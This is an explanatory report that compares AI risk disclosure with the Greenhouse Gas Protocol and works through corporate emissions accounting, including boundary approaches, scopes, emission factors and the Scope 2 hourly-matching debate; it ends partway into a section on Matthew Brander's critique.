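# The Greenhouse Gas Protocol as a precedent for standardized AI risk measurement

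## What the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a set of accounting standards that companies use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. It is run by the World Resources Institute (WRI), which does research on environment and development, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of more than 200 large companies. In late 1997 they agreed to work on a common way of counting emissions, and they brought environmental groups such as WWF and companies such as Shell and Tokyo Electric into a steering group. In 2001 they published the first edition of the Corporate Standard, the part of the Protocol meant for companies. The partnership, which calls itself GHG Protocol, reports that 97% of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed in 2023 to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from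 companies, used the Protocol.

A company that applies the Protocol produces an inventory, a full account of its greenhouse gas emissions for one year. It reports these emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, converting quantities of methane, nitrous oxide and the other gases according to how strongly each one warms the climate. Scope 1 covers the company's direct emissions, for instance from its own boilers and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from the production of its supplies to the use of its products.

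Several writers on AI governance now point to climate reporting as a model for reporting the risks that AI systems pose. "Climate reporting" is a loose term, and the proposals borrow different parts of it.

### Method, framework and rule

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a measurement method, a shared set of rules for calculating and classifying emissions. For example, when a haulage company in the European Union burns diesel in its trucks, the Protocol sets out how to convert litres of diesel into tonnes of CO2 equivalent and which scope those tonnes belong in.

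The haulage company then has to decide what to say about its emissions figure, such as who on the board is responsible for it, whether the company has a target, and how a higher diesel price would affect the business. A reporting framework lists the matters to cover. The European framework is a set of standards called the ESRS, which Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft by a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, summarizes. Its general disclosures fall into four categories: governance; strategy; the management of impacts, risks and opportunities; and metrics and targets. The company's emissions figure would go under metrics and targets.

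A separate disclosure rule determines whether the company has to publish anything. This is a law, regulation or listing requirement that obliges certain companies to report. If the haulage company is large enough, the rule that applies to it is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive.

In practice the layers overlap, since a law may contain its own list of topics or refer to somebody else's method. They are still worth distinguishing because each can exist without the others. The Protocol was a voluntary method for years before governments began to refer to it in climate disclosure laws. A legislature can also require companies to report on something that has no agreed method of measurement, and each company will then fill in the heading "metrics" as it sees fit.

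### What AI developers publish

In AI, the companies that matter most are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. When they release a model, they usually publish a safety report, sometimes called a system card or model report, that describes the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Much of the evidence in a safety report comes from capability evaluations, which test a model's abilities, especially those that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and test setup to bring out the model's full ability.

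Developers compare the results with risk thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk at which they (or a law) require stronger safeguards. The thresholds usually appear in a separate safety policy or safety framework that the company publishes in advance. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, traces the practice to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, the policies tend to include capability thresholds, a set of risks defined beforehand, triggers for new evaluations and, in some cases, channels for reporting incidents.

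Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A capability evaluation measures neither. A high score on a test of laboratory know-how is evidence that a model could help a would-be poisoner, but it doesn't establish how many such people there are, whether safeguards would stop them or how many victims there would be. Researchers mostly estimate the probabilities by asking experts. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks for the years 2025 to 2030. The specialists judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These are informed judgements, because there are few past cases to count. They also show how far the field is from a common unit, since deaths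 on that scale and financial losses fall into the same category.

### The layer that AI lacks

AI disclosure looks uneven across the three layers. Disclosure rules partly exist, since the EU and California already require frontier developers to report certain things. Reporting frameworks also exist, but most are drafts or voluntary schemes. The best known is the Hiroshima AI Process framework, which launched in February 2025 and received reports from 24 organizations in its first round. Saeri and colleagues report that reviewers found the answers high-level, uneven in scope and hard to compare or verify. A second version, from May 2026, replaces the open-ended questions with structured ones, but a company can still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

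The Partnership on AI draft is the clearest case of a framework without a calculation method. It follows the same four headings as the European climate standards, and under "metrics and targets" it suggests that companies report information such as model performance, AI incidents and audit results. It deliberately leaves the calculations to each company, arguing that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects are unsuited to numbers. It therefore recommends that companies use their judgement about which figures would help readers make decisions.

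Without a shared method, developers' risk reports are hard to compare. If two frontier developers each report that their new model falls below their threshold for help with biological weapons, they may have set different thresholds, run different tests and spent different amounts of time on elicitation. Both reports can be true without showing which model is more dangerous. Even a single company's claims can be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to establish whether the company had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

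Outsiders who want to study such disclosures at scale can do little more than count what companies mention. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports of British companies and found passages about actual harm from AI in seven of them. The paper concludes that this low number almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents and is little evidence of how often incidents happen. Saeri and colleagues reviewed the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of the 24 risks each company acknowledged. Among the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination and 15% mentioned misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nobody could infer the size of the risks from these figures, which only show what companies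 are willing to put in writing.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei et al., 2025) argues that markets can help govern AI through four channels: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence. Each would attach financial consequences to the risk of an AI system. An insurer would charge more to cover a careless developer, an investor would want a discount on the developer's shares, and a large customer might refuse to buy. The paper does not claim that markets alone can protect the public, but it does argue that standardized disclosure would give developers a strong incentive to be careful.

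The argument depends on the figures being good enough to act on. An insurer sets a premium from the probability of a loss and its likely size. If it cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it has to charge both about the same, and the careful one gets no reward for its care. Saeri and colleagues say something similar already happens when companies disclose AI risks, because they gain little credit for it and may attract criticism. A reporting framework alone would not solve the insurer's problem. If each company still measured risk in its own way, the insurer could not compare their reports to set premiums.

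*Position* (2026), which argues for technical standards for AI governance alongside laws, identifies the same gap and calls for a minimum set of standardized metrics that companies could report and others could compare and verify across borders. Its examples include energy consumption and bias, for which IBM, Google and Microsoft have all built measuring tools. Energy consumption has a physical unit, but the comparison with carbon gets difficult for risks that have none, such as the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic.

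### Who draws the parallel, and who doubts it

Saeri and colleagues make the most explicit use of the Protocol, comparing AI disclosure today to climate disclosure before common frameworks existed. In their account, climate reporting began as scattered voluntary statements. Researchers then surveyed these statements systematically, a task force of financial experts issued a common framework in 2017, and governments made reporting mandatory. Saeri and colleagues want AI disclosure to develop the same way, and they cite the Protocol's three scopes as a precedent for separating what a company does itself from what happens through its suppliers and customers. Under their proposal, every large company would report on a small core of AI risks, plus others that depend on its sector and its role, such as developer or user.

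This is a sensible plan for the second layer, but it leaves out part of the history of the first. By 2017 companies had been able to calculate their emissions with the Corporate Standard for sixteen years, so when the climate framework called for "emissions", they could report a number in a known unit. The survey that *Unmitigated?* supplies for AI measures disclosure instead. It would help a regulator decide which risks companies should write about, but it has no unit comparable to the tonne.

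In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) draws on emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits. He argues that such a system needs something measurable. For AI he proposes compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which cloud companies already log and bill by the hour. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute.

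Compute has attractions as a unit, but Christoph himself warns that "compute is not harm". In his design, the regulator decides how many permits a developer needs by multiplying compute by a risk factor from independent evaluations, so the design still depends on solving the problem of how to measure risk. The method for counting compute is also less settled than an electricity bill would suggest. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out that recent laws already use compute and development cost as proxies for capability and risk, and that ambiguities in the accounting could create loopholes. They propose seven principles for an accounting standard to close them.

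Kristian Rönn, who founded the carbon accounting company Normative and contributed to carbon accounting standards, later moved to AI governance. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), a podcast interview, he said he went into climate policy to learn how the world could govern a shared risk, at a time when hardly anyone took the dangers of AI seriously. In that work, he cared most about building standards for calculating company emissions and getting many countries to make them a legal requirement.

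Ioannis Ioannou, who teaches strategy at London Business School, agrees that environmental reporting has given investors and regulators a shared language and that nothing similar exists for AI's effects on society. But in the school's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom*, he gives reasons why the gap may be hard to close. Emissions are bad and the aim is to reduce them, whereas the same AI system can do both great good and great damage. Harm from a factory can be traced, but harm from AI arises from millions of separate decisions by the companies that build a tool, the firms that deploy it and the people who use it, so it is unclear whom to hold responsible. Much of the harm from AI also happens slowly and out of sight.

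Ioannou's objection about tracing harm is weaker against the Protocol, because no company that files an inventory traces its carbon dioxide to a particular flood or failed harvest. Companies only count tonnes. That is enough because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally whoever emits it and wherever, and climate scientists have already established how emissions lead to damage. The objection does show how much the accounting depends on this fixed relation. A unit of compute or a point on a capability evaluation has no such relation to harm, because the same model may be fairly safe behind one company's safeguards and dangerous without them.

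The value of the precedent therefore depends on details that the phrase "like carbon accounting" leaves out. One is what exactly the Protocol standardized, and where it left companies to choose or guess. Comparability between companies is not among the five principles of the Corporate Standard, although admirers often credit the Protocol with achieving it, and whether the figures allow it is an empirical question. Another is whether anything in AI risk could serve as a common unit, as the tonne does for emissions. If nothing can, the remaining question is what a method would need instead before an insurer, an investor or a legislature could rely on it.

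## How a company calculates its emissions

The Corporate Standard sets out how a company calculates its total emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Starting from its legal structure, the company decides which operations count as its own, sorts their emission sources into scopes, calculates the emissions from each source and adds them up. It also picks a base year against which to compare later totals. Some of these steps are arithmetic, but others require decisions that can change the total far more than an arithmetic error would.

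The current edition of the GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* dates from 2004 and rests on five principles, which are meant to guide companies where the detailed rules are ambiguous. Relevance means that the inventory reflects the company's real emissions and helps its readers make decisions. Completeness means counting every source within the chosen boundary and justifying any omissions. Consistency means using the same methods from year to year, so that readers can follow one company's emissions over time. Transparency means disclosing assumptions, methods and data sources in enough detail that an outsider with the same data would get the same result. Accuracy means that estimates aren't systematically too high or too low, and that the company reduces uncertainty as far as practicable.

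These principles can conflict. The cosmetics retailer The Body Shop, one of the case studies in the 2004 edition, had nearly 2,000 shops and often couldn't get separate energy readings for those inside shopping centres. To keep its inventory complete, it had to include these shops using rough numbers. The company asked shops to look for real consumption data first and to estimate from floor area, equipment and hours of use only if they found none.

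Companies would also like to ignore very small sources. GHG Protocol rejected a minimum size in 2004, reasoning that a company must calculate a source's emissions to know whether they fall below the minimum, and by then it already has the figure. The draft of the next edition, however, would let companies exclude up to 1% of Scope 1 and 1% of Scope 2 emissions.

### Which operations count

A company that wholly owns all its operations gets the same boundary whichever approach it takes. The choice matters for joint ventures and partly owned businesses, and GHG Protocol allows three approaches:

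- Equity share: the company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in an operation, which is normally the percentage it owns.
- Financial control: the company counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct that operation's financial and operating policies in order to profit from it. If partners hold this control jointly, each counts its equity share.
- Operational control: the company counts all the emissions of an operation if it has full authority to introduce and carry out its own operating policies there. In practice this is usually the company that holds the operating licence.

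Suppose the haulage company from the earlier example also owns half of a cement plant that emits 40,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year.

| Approach | Who controls the plant | Tonnes the haulage company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | Makes no difference | 20,000 |
| Operational control | The haulage company | 40,000 |
| Operational control | Its partner | 0 |
| Financial control | The haulage company | 40,000 |
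| Financial control | Both jointly | 20,000 |
| Financial control | Its partner | 0 |

The plant burns the same fuel in every row, but the two owners' figures may not add up to its emissions. If both use equity share, they report 40,000 tonnes between them. If the partner runs the plant and reports by operational control while the haulage company reports by equity share, the total is 60,000. If they swap approaches, it is 20,000. The GHG Protocol tolerates double counting in voluntary reports as long as companies disclose their approach, but not in emissions trading, where each tonne has a price.

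When a company counts emissions based on control, its ownership share can be a poor guide to how much of a venture's emissions it counts. In the 2004 edition's worked example, a fictional chemicals group owns 43% of one venture and counts all of that venture's emissions, whether the test is financial or operational control. It owns 56% of another and counts none, because it controls neither that venture's finances nor its operations.

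Each approach has decent arguments for it. Equity share assigns emissions to whoever profits from them and gives investors the fullest view of what a company might have to pay for. Control assigns them to whoever can reduce them, which is fairer to managers and gives regulators somebody to hold to account. At the time of the 2004 edition, BP reported by equity share, in line with its financial accounts, and Shell by operational control, in line with its health, safety and environmental policies. Anyone comparing the two oil companies' totals would therefore have been comparing figures based on different definitions of the company.

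### The plan to narrow the choice

In 2004 GHG Protocol loosened this part of the standard by letting companies report on either equity share or control, though it still encouraged them to calculate both. The revision now under way would tighten it again. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress report on the draft, proposes to abolish equity share, which only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed their emissions to CDP in 2023 used. It recommends financial control, redefined so that the inventory covers the same entities as the company's consolidated financial statements. If this gives an incomplete picture, the draft says the company should also report emissions over which it has only operational control, separately from its total.

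Under the draft, a company could still use operational control, but it would have to explain why. A vote in July 2026 favoured recommending that it also publish a comparison of what each approach would include. GHG Protocol would limit the choice because investors want comparable figures. It would keep some choice because the disclosure programmes that build on the standard have different boundary rules, and companies need to be able to comply with all of them.

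The draft would also make Scope 3 compulsory. If the haulage company had no financial control over the cement plant, it would still have to report its 20,000-tonne share as an investment under Scope 3. The emissions would stay in the inventory, but in a part that tends to get less scrutiny.

The working group drafting the text has not yet agreed on all of it. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) from July record an indicative poll on the wording of the extra report on operational control, in which 22 of 41 members gave full support, seven wanted minor edits, seven opposed it and five abstained. Members were more divided on leased property. Of 42 members, 13 wanted to follow the balance sheet, nine wanted to assign emissions to whoever has the right to use the asset, 12 wanted the rule to depend on the company's boundary approach, and eight abstained. The choice matters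 because under a balance-sheet rule a company could lower its Scope 1 figure by moving from owned trucks to certain short leases while burning just as much diesel.

GHG Protocol is now developing the revised standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and has delayed it. At the end of 2025, it expected a public consultation in mid-2026 and publication by the end of 2027. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), the consultation should now start in the second quarter of 2027, with publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, all three approaches remain available.

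### Sorting the sources

After setting its boundary, the company assigns each source to one of the three scopes. Diesel burned in its own trucks counts as Scope 1, while diesel burned in a contractor's trucks counts as Scope 3. The 2004 edition requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 and leaves Scope 3 optional.

The split between scopes depends heavily on how a company organizes its business. DHL Express Nordic, another case study in the GHG Protocol, reported 7,265 tonnes in Scope 1, 52 tonnes in Scope 2 and 327,634 tonnes in Scope 3. Outside firms did most of its driving, so a competitor that made the same journeys in its own trucks would have reported most of those tonnes in Scope 1. Someone who compared only Scope 1 emissions would have thought DHL was far cleaner.

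Scope 1 covers four kinds of source: fuel burned for heat or power, chemical processes such as cement-making, vehicles, and leaks. Companies report carbon dioxide from burning biomass separately, so the Scope 1 total excludes CO2 from biofuel blended into diesel. The scopes include seven gases or groups of gases: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, two families of fluorinated gases (HFCs and PFCs), sulphur hexafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride. Older coolants called CFCs also warm the climate, but they fall under a different treaty and are outside the scopes. GHG Protocol points out that a company's reported emissions can therefore rise when it replaces a CFC with an HFC.

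### From litres to tonnes

For most sources the company doesn't measure the gas itself. It calculates the gas from something that is easier to measure:

emissions = sum of (activity × emission factor × warming potential)

The activity is a measured quantity of something the company did, such as litres of diesel burned. The emission factor is the amount of a gas that one unit of the activity releases. The global warming potential converts that amount into CO2 equivalent. It is the warming a tonne of the gas causes over a chosen period divided by the warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes over the same period, so carbon dioxide always has a value of 1.

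Companies rarely calculate their own emission factors for common fuels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, publishes default values for national inventories, and agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish factors for companies. GHG Protocol also offers calculation tools consistent with the IPCC's methods. The EPA's factor for diesel is 10.21 kilograms of carbon dioxide per US gallon, or about 2.7 kilograms per litre.

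Basic chemistry gives nearly the same number. A litre of diesel contains roughly 0.73 kilograms of carbon. When the diesel burns, each carbon atom, with a mass of 12 units, combines with two oxygen atoms to form a carbon dioxide molecule with a mass of 44. Multiplying 0.73 by 44/12 gives about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre.

Say the haulage company burns 100,000 litres of fossil diesel in a year, and its fuelling station for gas-powered trucks leaks one tonne of methane. The leaked gas is already a greenhouse gas, so its emission factor is 1. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives methane from fossil sources a warming potential of 29.8 over 100 years and 82.5 over 20 years.

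| Source | Activity | Emission factor | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 100 years | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 100,000 litres | 2.7 kg CO2 per litre | 270 | 270 |
| Methane leak | 1 tonne | 1 tonne per tonne | 29.8 | 82.5 |
| Total | | | 299.8 | 352.5 |

(A full inventory would add the small amounts of methane and nitrous oxide in the trucks' exhaust.)

The methane figure nearly triples at the shorter horizon because methane is a strong greenhouse gas that mostly breaks down within a couple of decades, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A longer horizon includes more years after the methane has gone. The shorter horizon raises this company's total by about 18%, but it would nearly triple the total for a gas producer whose emissions were mostly leaks.

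The Protocol requires companies to use a 100-year time horizon, so a company can't choose the one that makes its emissions look lowest. But the global warming potential assigned to each gas changes as the science does. The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave methane a 100-year value of 25, so a company still using that value would report a one-tonne methane leak as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

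The choice of boundary changes the company's total by up to 40,000 tonnes, while the choice of time horizon changes it by 53. Without the cement plant, the company emits about 300 tonnes. With the plant, the total is 20,300 tonnes under equity share. Under operational control, it is 40,300 tonnes if the company operates the plant and 300 if it doesn't.

### Comparing one year with another

One year's total doesn't show whether a company is cutting its emissions, so the company chooses a base year and compares later inventories with it. Mergers can distort this comparison. Leaving the cement plant aside, suppose the haulage company emitted 300 tonnes in its base year and later buys a rival that emitted 200 tonnes that year. The combined company now emits 480 tonnes. That is 60% more than the haulage company's original base-year figure, even though the two fleets together emit 20 tonnes less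 than they did that year.

The Corporate Standard therefore requires the company to recalculate its base-year emissions as if it had already owned the rival, if the change is significant. The base-year figure becomes 500 tonnes, and the combined firm has cut emissions by 4%. The same rule stops a company from presenting the sale of its dirtiest division as a reduction. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary growth. If the company buys new trucks and drives more, the base-year figure stays the same and emissions go up.

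Financial reporting, by contrast, treats the purchase or sale of a business prospectively, as KPMG's *GHG emissions reporting* (2025) explains, so the accounts include the rival only from the day of the deal. A company that wants its emissions to line up with its financial statements has to reconcile the figures for earlier years, when only the emissions figures include the rival.

The 2004 edition lets companies decide how large a change must be to count as significant. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) from August show the working group discussing a threshold of 5%. Two objections were that 5% of a very large company's emissions may exceed another company's entire inventory, and that several small acquisitions, none significant alone, can add up over the years. One member opposed any fixed number because an error of less than 5% can still decide whether a company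 has met its target, while another thought a number would at least give readers an idea of what is reasonable.

Whatever the threshold for adjusting base-year emissions, a company may lack the old data it needs to do so. For example, a company that outsources its deliveries may not have recorded their fuel separately in the base year, so it can't move the right number of tonnes from Scope 1 to Scope 3. In the August poll, 19 of 36 members still wanted to require such adjustments, and 11 wanted to recommend them.

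### Why Scope 1 is comparatively solid

The diesel figure is about as reliable as corporate environmental accounting gets. It is the mass of a physical substance emitted over a year that has already ended, so the company doesn't need to forecast. The fuel was metered and invoiced, and an auditor can compare the invoice with the supplier's records. The carbon content of diesel varies little, and the factor that converts litres into tonnes comes from a public body with no stake in the company's results. Two accountants with the same invoices and the same boundary should arrive at nearly the same total.

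The methane figure is less reliable, even though it has the same place in the formula, because nobody meters leaks. The company might infer the leakage from the difference between the gas it bought and the gas it sold or burned, or apply a standard leakage rate to its equipment. Either estimate can be far off. The reliability of a Scope 1 total therefore depends on the company's mix of sources, and a haulier's total will usually be more reliable than a gas network's.

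A company that leases a building or vehicle may know only what it paid for fuel, not how many litres it used. It could multiply the dollars by average emissions per dollar, but then a 10% rise in the price of diesel would look like a 10% rise in emissions. In July, GHG Protocol recorded the working group's preliminary position, which is to forbid such spend-based factors in Scope 1. Members disagreed about whether to accept spending data at all. Of 37 members, 18 would let companies convert dollars into litres before calculating emissions, and 14 would accept only physical units.

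Even with perfect meters, a company's emissions inventory would depend on two value judgments. Setting the boundary requires deciding whether those who own an operation or those who run it are responsible for its emissions. Setting the time horizon requires deciding how much warming in the next two decades matters relative to later warming. The GHG Protocol set the time horizon by convention, so all companies convert methane to its carbon dioxide equivalent over 100 years, whether or not that is the best period. It let each company choose its own boundary, so two owners of the same cement plant can follow the rules and report different emissions from it.

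## How one electricity purchase yields two different figures

A company that draws electricity from a shared grid can't know which power station supplied it, because the grid mixes the output of wind farms, gas plants and coal plants. Scope 2 reporting therefore relies on a convention for dividing power stations' emissions among their customers. Since 2015 the Protocol has had two such conventions, and a company can report 40,000 tonnes under one and nothing under the other for the same electricity.

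### Grid averages and contracts

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes two methods for calculating emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based method multiplies a company's consumption by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the grid where it operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Companies must report the location-based figure and, where contractual information exists, the market-based figure.

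The usual evidence of such a purchase is an energy attribute certificate, which Americans call a renewable energy certificate. A wind farm typically receives one for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. Only the certificate's holder may claim that MWh. Some companies buy just the certificates. Others get them through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a particular wind or solar farm. Developers often need such a contract before they can build.

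Suppose a factory uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per MWh. Its location-based figure is 100,000 × 0.4, or 40,000 tonnes. If it buys a certificate for every MWh, its market-based figure is zero. At an assumed price of one dollar per certificate, the factory reduces its market-based figure by 40,000 tonnes for $100,000, or $2.50 a tonne, without changing any equipment.

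Someone else should now be reporting those tonnes. Suppose the grid has one other customer, which also uses 100,000 MWh. Half the power comes from wind farms that emit nothing and half from fossil plants that emit 0.8 tonnes per MWh, so the grid average is 0.4 tonnes per MWh. The factory buys all the wind certificates.

| Method | Factory (tonnes) | Other customer (tonnes) | Sum (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
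| Location-based | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Market-based, other customer uses the residual mix | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Market-based, other customer uses the grid average | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The residual mix is the emission rate of the electricity that nobody has claimed, here 0.8 tonnes per MWh. When the other customer uses it, the two inventories add up to the power stations' actual emissions, which are 80,000 tonnes in every row. Where no residual mix is available, though, the current rules let that customer use the grid average, and half the emissions then appear in neither inventory.

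### Lower figures without lower emissions

If the wind farms already exist and would run anyway, the factory's purchase changes only who may claim their output. The purchase reduces emissions if the money leads somebody to build clean generation that wouldn't otherwise exist, or keeps a clean plant from closing. The evidence suggests that ordinary certificates don't often do either.

A 2022 study by Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change* examined 115 companies whose climate goals the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had certified. SBTi is a partnership that assesses corporate targets, and one of its partners, WRI, also co-runs the Protocol. Certificates accounted for most of the reductions in the companies' reported Scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*.

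The study also projected that, unless the accounting changes, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts companies have pledged will not correspond to a real reduction, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. This projection is less certain than the finding about past reports because it depends on how companies will meet their targets and assumes that certificates lead to little new clean generation.

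A Princeton team tested something close to that premise by modelling how different buying strategies would affect the US electricity system. Under annual matching, the most common strategy, a company buys enough clean energy to equal its total consumption for the year, regardless of when that energy is generated. Princeton Engineering reports that this was almost entirely ineffective at reducing long-term emissions. Matching consumption with clean generation in each hour was the only strategy the team studied that consistently lowered emissions across the system. Annual matching likely does so little partly because wind and solar are now cheap enough in many places that developers would build them without extra money from certificates, so companies can easily match their annual consumption with energy from plants that would have existed anyway.

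The Electric Power Research Institute's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* concludes more cautiously that round-the-clock matching can cut emissions, but that the effect varies with policy incentives, regional conditions and the technologies available. Both analyses rely on models of what buyers would cause, not on observations of power stations built because of a certificate.

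The choice of figure matters a lot for technology companies, whose data centres use large and growing amounts of electricity. Carbon Market Watch's *2025 Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2025) found that the sector widely relies on market-based figures, which casts doubt on what its climate targets and neutrality pledges mean. It also found that these companies often leave out the third-party data centres they use, and neither Scope 2 method can correct for electricity that a company never counted. The monitor credits Google and Microsoft with early moves towards hourly matching. Stauffer's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (2026) describes how Google now tracks its clean energy by the hour, using certificates that record when the electricity was generated.

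### Matching hour by hour

GHG Protocol began revising the Scope 2 guidance in 2022. In July 2025 its standards board voted 10 to 1 to consult on changes to the market-based method, and the consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026. The existing rule asks companies to match certificates to consumption "as close as possible" in time, and in practice matching within a year is accepted. The draft would require large organizations to match them hour by hour.

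Suppose the factory uses 10 MWh an hour, or 240 MWh a day. A solar farm under contract produces 24 MWh an hour for ten hours, also 240 MWh, so a daily or annual total shows a perfect match. When matching is hourly, the factory can count only the smaller of its consumption and the farm's output in each hour. That is 10 MWh in each of the ten sunny hours and nothing in the other fourteen, so the match is 100 MWh, or 42% of the factory's consumption. The midday surplus can't cover use at night unless the factory stores it.

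Suppose the factory adds wind power and batteries and matches 70% of its electricity use over the year. At the grid average of 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the remaining 30,000 MWh raise the market-based figure from zero to 12,000 tonnes. The draft would be stricter because it would abolish the fallback to the grid average. For unmatched electricity, the factory would have to use the residual mix factor or, where there is none, a fossil-based factor. At 0.8 tonnes per MWh, it would report 24,000 tonnes.

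A second new condition, deliverability, would require the clean generator to be somewhere from which its power could plausibly reach the customer. According to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), buyers could use certificates only from generators on an electrically linked grid, and price differences between neighbouring grids could serve as evidence of spare transmission capacity.

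The draft would also soften its requirements in several ways. Smaller users could keep matching annually, and companies without hourly meters could estimate their consumption from standard load profiles, which describe how a typical customer's use varies over the day. A legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts. These were the popular parts of the draft. Argus Media reports that 76% of 748 respondents backed the exemptions and about 90% of 801 backed the legacy clause.

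Hourly matching itself did badly. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the ratings by type of respondent.

| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academia and research | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |

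Deliverability had somewhat more support, with 30% of 875 respondents in favour and 59% against. Respondents were self-selected, and some on both sides had a financial interest. Companies would pay for the change, while firms that sell emissions software would gain customers from it. The near-even split among academics and nonprofits is more informative, although the groups are small, because it shows that the resistance isn't only about cost.

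### The case for stricter matching

Supporters' first argument for hourly matching is accuracy. Of the respondents who favoured it, 96% chose the reason that it better reflects how grids work and prevents claims such as using solar power at night. An inventory is supposed to describe emissions from a company's activities, and a factory that draws on gas plants after dark isn't using solar power then, even if its solar certificates match its total consumption for the year. A common time interval would also make differences between two companies' purchases easier to interpret.

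Supporters of hourly matching also expect it to improve investment. Annual matching gives a company no reason to care when clean power is scarce. Hourly matching makes certificates for a windless winter evening more valuable than those for a sunny noon, so money should move towards storage, flexible demand and clean plants that can run at any time. The Princeton results support this argument, at least for companies that match most of their hours.

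Supporters argue that the change is feasible because many power markets already settle trades at intervals of an hour or less, and Britain, Australia and Taiwan have made progress on issuing hourly certificates. Stone reports in *'No longer fit for purpose'* that 13 investors with more than $1.2 trillion in assets issued a joint statement urging GHG Protocol to update the guidance.

### The case for keeping it easier

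The companies' main argument is that stricter rules could leave the world with less clean energy. A company has a reason to spend money on renewables if a simple purchase lets it claim zero emissions. If it must still report 12,000 or 24,000 tonnes after spending the same amount, it may decide not to buy. *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol* reports their warning that stricter rules would slow the corporate energy transition, and 87% of those who opposed hourly matching in the consultation feared that it could discourage voluntary purchases worldwide.

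Deliverability illustrates this objection. If the factory's grid were already clean, a solar farm it financed in a country that burns mostly coal would probably displace more emissions than another wind farm at home, yet the factory could no longer count the solar farm. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a nonprofit that works on emissions data, argues in Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that the debate has overlooked cheap and more effective options.

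Respondents also objected to the cost and the lack of infrastructure. Hourly claims need hourly meter readings, time-stamped certificates and auditors who can check both. Respondents named China, Japan, Nigeria and Kenya among the places where these systems fall short. Of the opponents, 86% cited the burden on reporting organizations and 71% doubted that inventories would become meaningfully more accurate. Many opponents would accept hourly matching if it were optional.

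The warning about lost investment is plausible but overstated. If annual certificates barely affect emissions, a smaller market for them would do the climate little harm. The harm would be serious if companies also stopped signing power purchase agreements for new plants. Trellis reports that fewer companies have signed such agreements for wind and solar in 2026, but the former Schneider Electric executive it cites blames both high prices, driven by data centre demand, and uncertainty about the accounting rules. The decline therefore doesn't show what effect the rules themselves would have.

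### Brander's objection to both sides

Matthew Brander, a carbon accounting researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a co-author of the 2022 study, thinks the market-based method fails with or without hourly matching. He separates the question of whether the figure describes a company's emissions from the question of whether the purchases behind it reduce anyone's emissions, which the dispute tends to conflate.

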